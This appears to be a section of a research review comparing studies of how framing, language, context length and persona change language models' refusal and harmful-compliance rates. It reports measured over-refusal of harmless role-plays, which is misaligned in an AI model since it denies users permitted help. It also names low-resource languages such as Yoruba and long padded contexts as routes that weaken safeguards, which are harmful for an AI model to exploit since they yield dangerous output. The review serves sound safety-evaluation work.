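Framing effects are hard to summarize because the term covers many kinds of change. Of the framings described earlier, the claim of prior approval in Bonás and colleagues' experiment raised the rate of harmful actions by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while Kanke's political campaign framing raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate by 67 points.

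The effect of a framing can also depend on the content it is combined with. In one experiment in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, a framing that encouraged the model to imitate earlier financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 66.4% when that advice was harmful, but had no effect when the advice was safe.

Fictional framing, often associated with getting around refusals, can also cause false refusals. The harmless prompts in Yuan and colleagues' XSB test set include role-plays, such as a question about a mage's magic. Qwen2-VL fully refused 49% of these role-plays, compared with 23% of all the harmless prompts, and DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 37%, compared with 13%. DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the role-plays. The role-plays also contain different requests from the other prompts, so the fictional setting may not be the only cause.

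The same researchers built a second test set, MS-XSB, in which the framing makes the request legitimate. Each of its 30 scenarios, such as a German lesson or a magical civilization, comes with 20 requests that are safe within the scenario but often unsafe outside it. Removing the context sharply raised DeepSeek-Coder's full refusal rate, in some comparisons by more than 40 points. The rate changed by less than 20 points in the other three models.

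The Chinese study varied the request itself, from asking for something good about a social group to asking for something toxic. All four models refused the negative versions more often. The toxic version raised DeepSeek's toxicity score by about 0.07, compared with up to 0.13 for the choice of social group and nearly 0.40 for persona.

Those three figures come close to a ranking of prompt factors for harmful output, at least for one model. The study fitted a separate regression for each factor, but it tested every combination, so the factors were independent. The separate regressions should therefore give nearly the same effects as a joint one. The match isn't exact because only responses that weren't refusals have toxicity scores, and some combinations led to more refusals than others.

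### Language

The language of a harmful request can greatly affect how often models refuse it, mainly when the language has little training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested several model families in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in languages with little.

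Wang and colleagues published the rate at which three models from 2024 complied with 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. All three complied most in Yoruba, followed by Korean and Japanese:

| Model | English | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 2.4% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.4% | 2.6% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

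Wang and colleagues tested every model in every language, so their 42 rates are enough to divide up the variance. With equal weights, the shares are:

| Languages included | Language | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| All except Yoruba | 43% | 40% | 17% |

Whether language is overwhelmingly important or about as important as the model depends on Yoruba, which also had the worst translations in the study.

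Differences between widely spoken languages are usually smaller. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human verdicts, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English. The results varied by type of harm, with the weakest protection against jailbreaks and the strongest against intellectual property violations.

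*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of a prompt instead of the whole. Across four models, the estimated effects on refusal ranged from 0.5 to 13.7 points for Spanish and from −0.5 to 5.3 points for Chinese. Only the 13.7-point effect, for Spanish in a Mistral model, remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The effect of language on refusals can depend on the topic. *PowerBench* (2026), which tested requests that would shift power, found that 22 models refused about as often in Chinese as they did on average across its eight languages. It cites work by Pan and Xu (2026) in which models developed in China refused questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. An experiment with a single topic could therefore miss a language effect or exaggerate it.

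A low rate of harm in a less common language may only mean that the model can't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* examined what agents wrote when they received a harmful request and didn't use a tool. Only 2.0% of these responses were harmful. Two models with 27 to 31 billion parameters refused about 97% of the time. Smaller models refused only 66% of the time in Lao and 54% in Haitian Creole, and some of their other responses showed that they couldn't understand or answer in the language. A more capable successor might understand the same requests and comply.

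Larger models aren't always safe. Gemma-4-31B directly answered between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo. Qwen-3.5-27B directly answered none in any of the seven languages.

Researchers disagree about why safeguards fail in some languages. Wang and colleagues found that models often represent harmful and harmless requests too similarly in languages other than English, which weakens the signal to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* found that a score computed from the model's internal state could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in all 23 languages. Its performance was above 0.85 in most of them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper argues that the models detect the harm but fail to act on it. This explanation fits the paper's refusal rates better, because the same models still answered harmless requests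 in these languages, so they must have understood at least some of them. If it is right, improving a model's understanding of a language such as Yoruba won't be enough to make it refuse harmful requests in that language.

### Context length

Longer contexts can raise or lower refusal rates. Hadeliya and colleagues gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by random tokens. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The size of that fall is unclear because the final rate is about 10% in the paper's abstract but half the initial rate in its results. GPT-5 refused very often throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then much more often near its 128,000-token limit.

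The study used one version of each of 44 tasks, so a refusal rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points. The changes in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast are too large to be due to chance.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and its refusal rate was lower again at 800,000 tokens. An agent that has lost track of its task may produce text that a judge counts as a refusal.

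Long conversations lengthen a context more naturally. In MS-XSB, DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of requests in the first five turns but only 56% over all 20, which implies about 51% in turns 6 to 20. Qwen2-VL's rate fell from just under 40% to 27%.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that accumulate as the conversation goes on, but their experiment is better evidence about framing than about length. The amount of text can't be the cause after the fifth turn, because each request came with at most the model's last four replies. They supplied the scenario only at the first turn, so the model later had to infer from its own replies that a dangerous-sounding request was part of a German lesson. Some of the late refusals may therefore have been reasonable. Each request also always appeared at the same turn, so the later ones may have been harder.

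*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used a better design, which also crosses context length with persona. Seven models held conversations of more than 100 rounds, either as one of eight fictional characters or with no persona. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and asked the same safe and unsafe questions from XSTest at each point.

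At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more unsafe questions and refused more safe ones than models without one. As the conversation went on, they refused more unsafe questions and approached the refusal rate of models without a persona. In one example, Gemma 3 27B in character answered a question about hurting somebody at the start but refused it after 102 rounds.

The persona's effect seems to fade over the conversation. The number of word patterns that distinguished responses with a persona from those without one fell by 41% between the first round and the last. Testing only single prompts would therefore overstate how much a persona affects harmful completions late in a conversation.

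False refusals, by contrast, increased when the conversation was an interview with the character, but not when the user asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans. The type of conversation can matter as well as its length, so experimenters who pad a prompt with earlier turns should try more than one type.

Length may also change the effect of language. *PowerBench* cites a study by Marx and Dunaiski (2026) in which the choice of language significantly changed how often models produced harmful output over several turns, but made no significant difference when the user sent only one request.

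### Comparing results across studies

No published study appears to have crossed all four factors and reported Sobol indices for harmful completions. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the most similar method. It computed first-order Sobol indices for language models that make credit and admission decisions, but the factors were facts about the applicant. It used the indices to test whether changing a model's internal representation of gender also changed how much the model relied on the other facts.

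Existing experiments show that each of the four factors can have a large effect. Persona changed GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate by 67 points, and the campaign framing changed GPT-5.5's by the same amount. Language changed Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance by 81 points, and context length changed GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate by about 35 points. A tester therefore can't safely hold any of the four at one level without screening it first.

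These figures can't be used to rank the factors, because the studies used different models, requests and judges. Each figure is also among the largest effects in its study and depends on the levels the researchers chose. For example, the language figure would be 27 points without Yoruba.

Comparing results for a model that appears in several studies removes only one of these differences. Llama-3.1-8B refused 6% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona, so persona can't have raised its average false refusal rate on that task by more than 6 points. Language had a far larger effect on the same model's compliance with harmful requests, but that is a different outcome, so the comparison doesn't show which factor matters more for either one.

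A safer comparison is whether a factor has the same effect in different models. Wang and colleagues found that the same three of 14 languages were the most dangerous in all three models they tested. Personas raised toxicity in all four Chinese models but had mixed effects on refusals, and a longer context had opposite effects on GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. A tester with a new model can reasonably start with the languages that were dangerous in earlier models, but has to measure the effect of context length on the new model itself.
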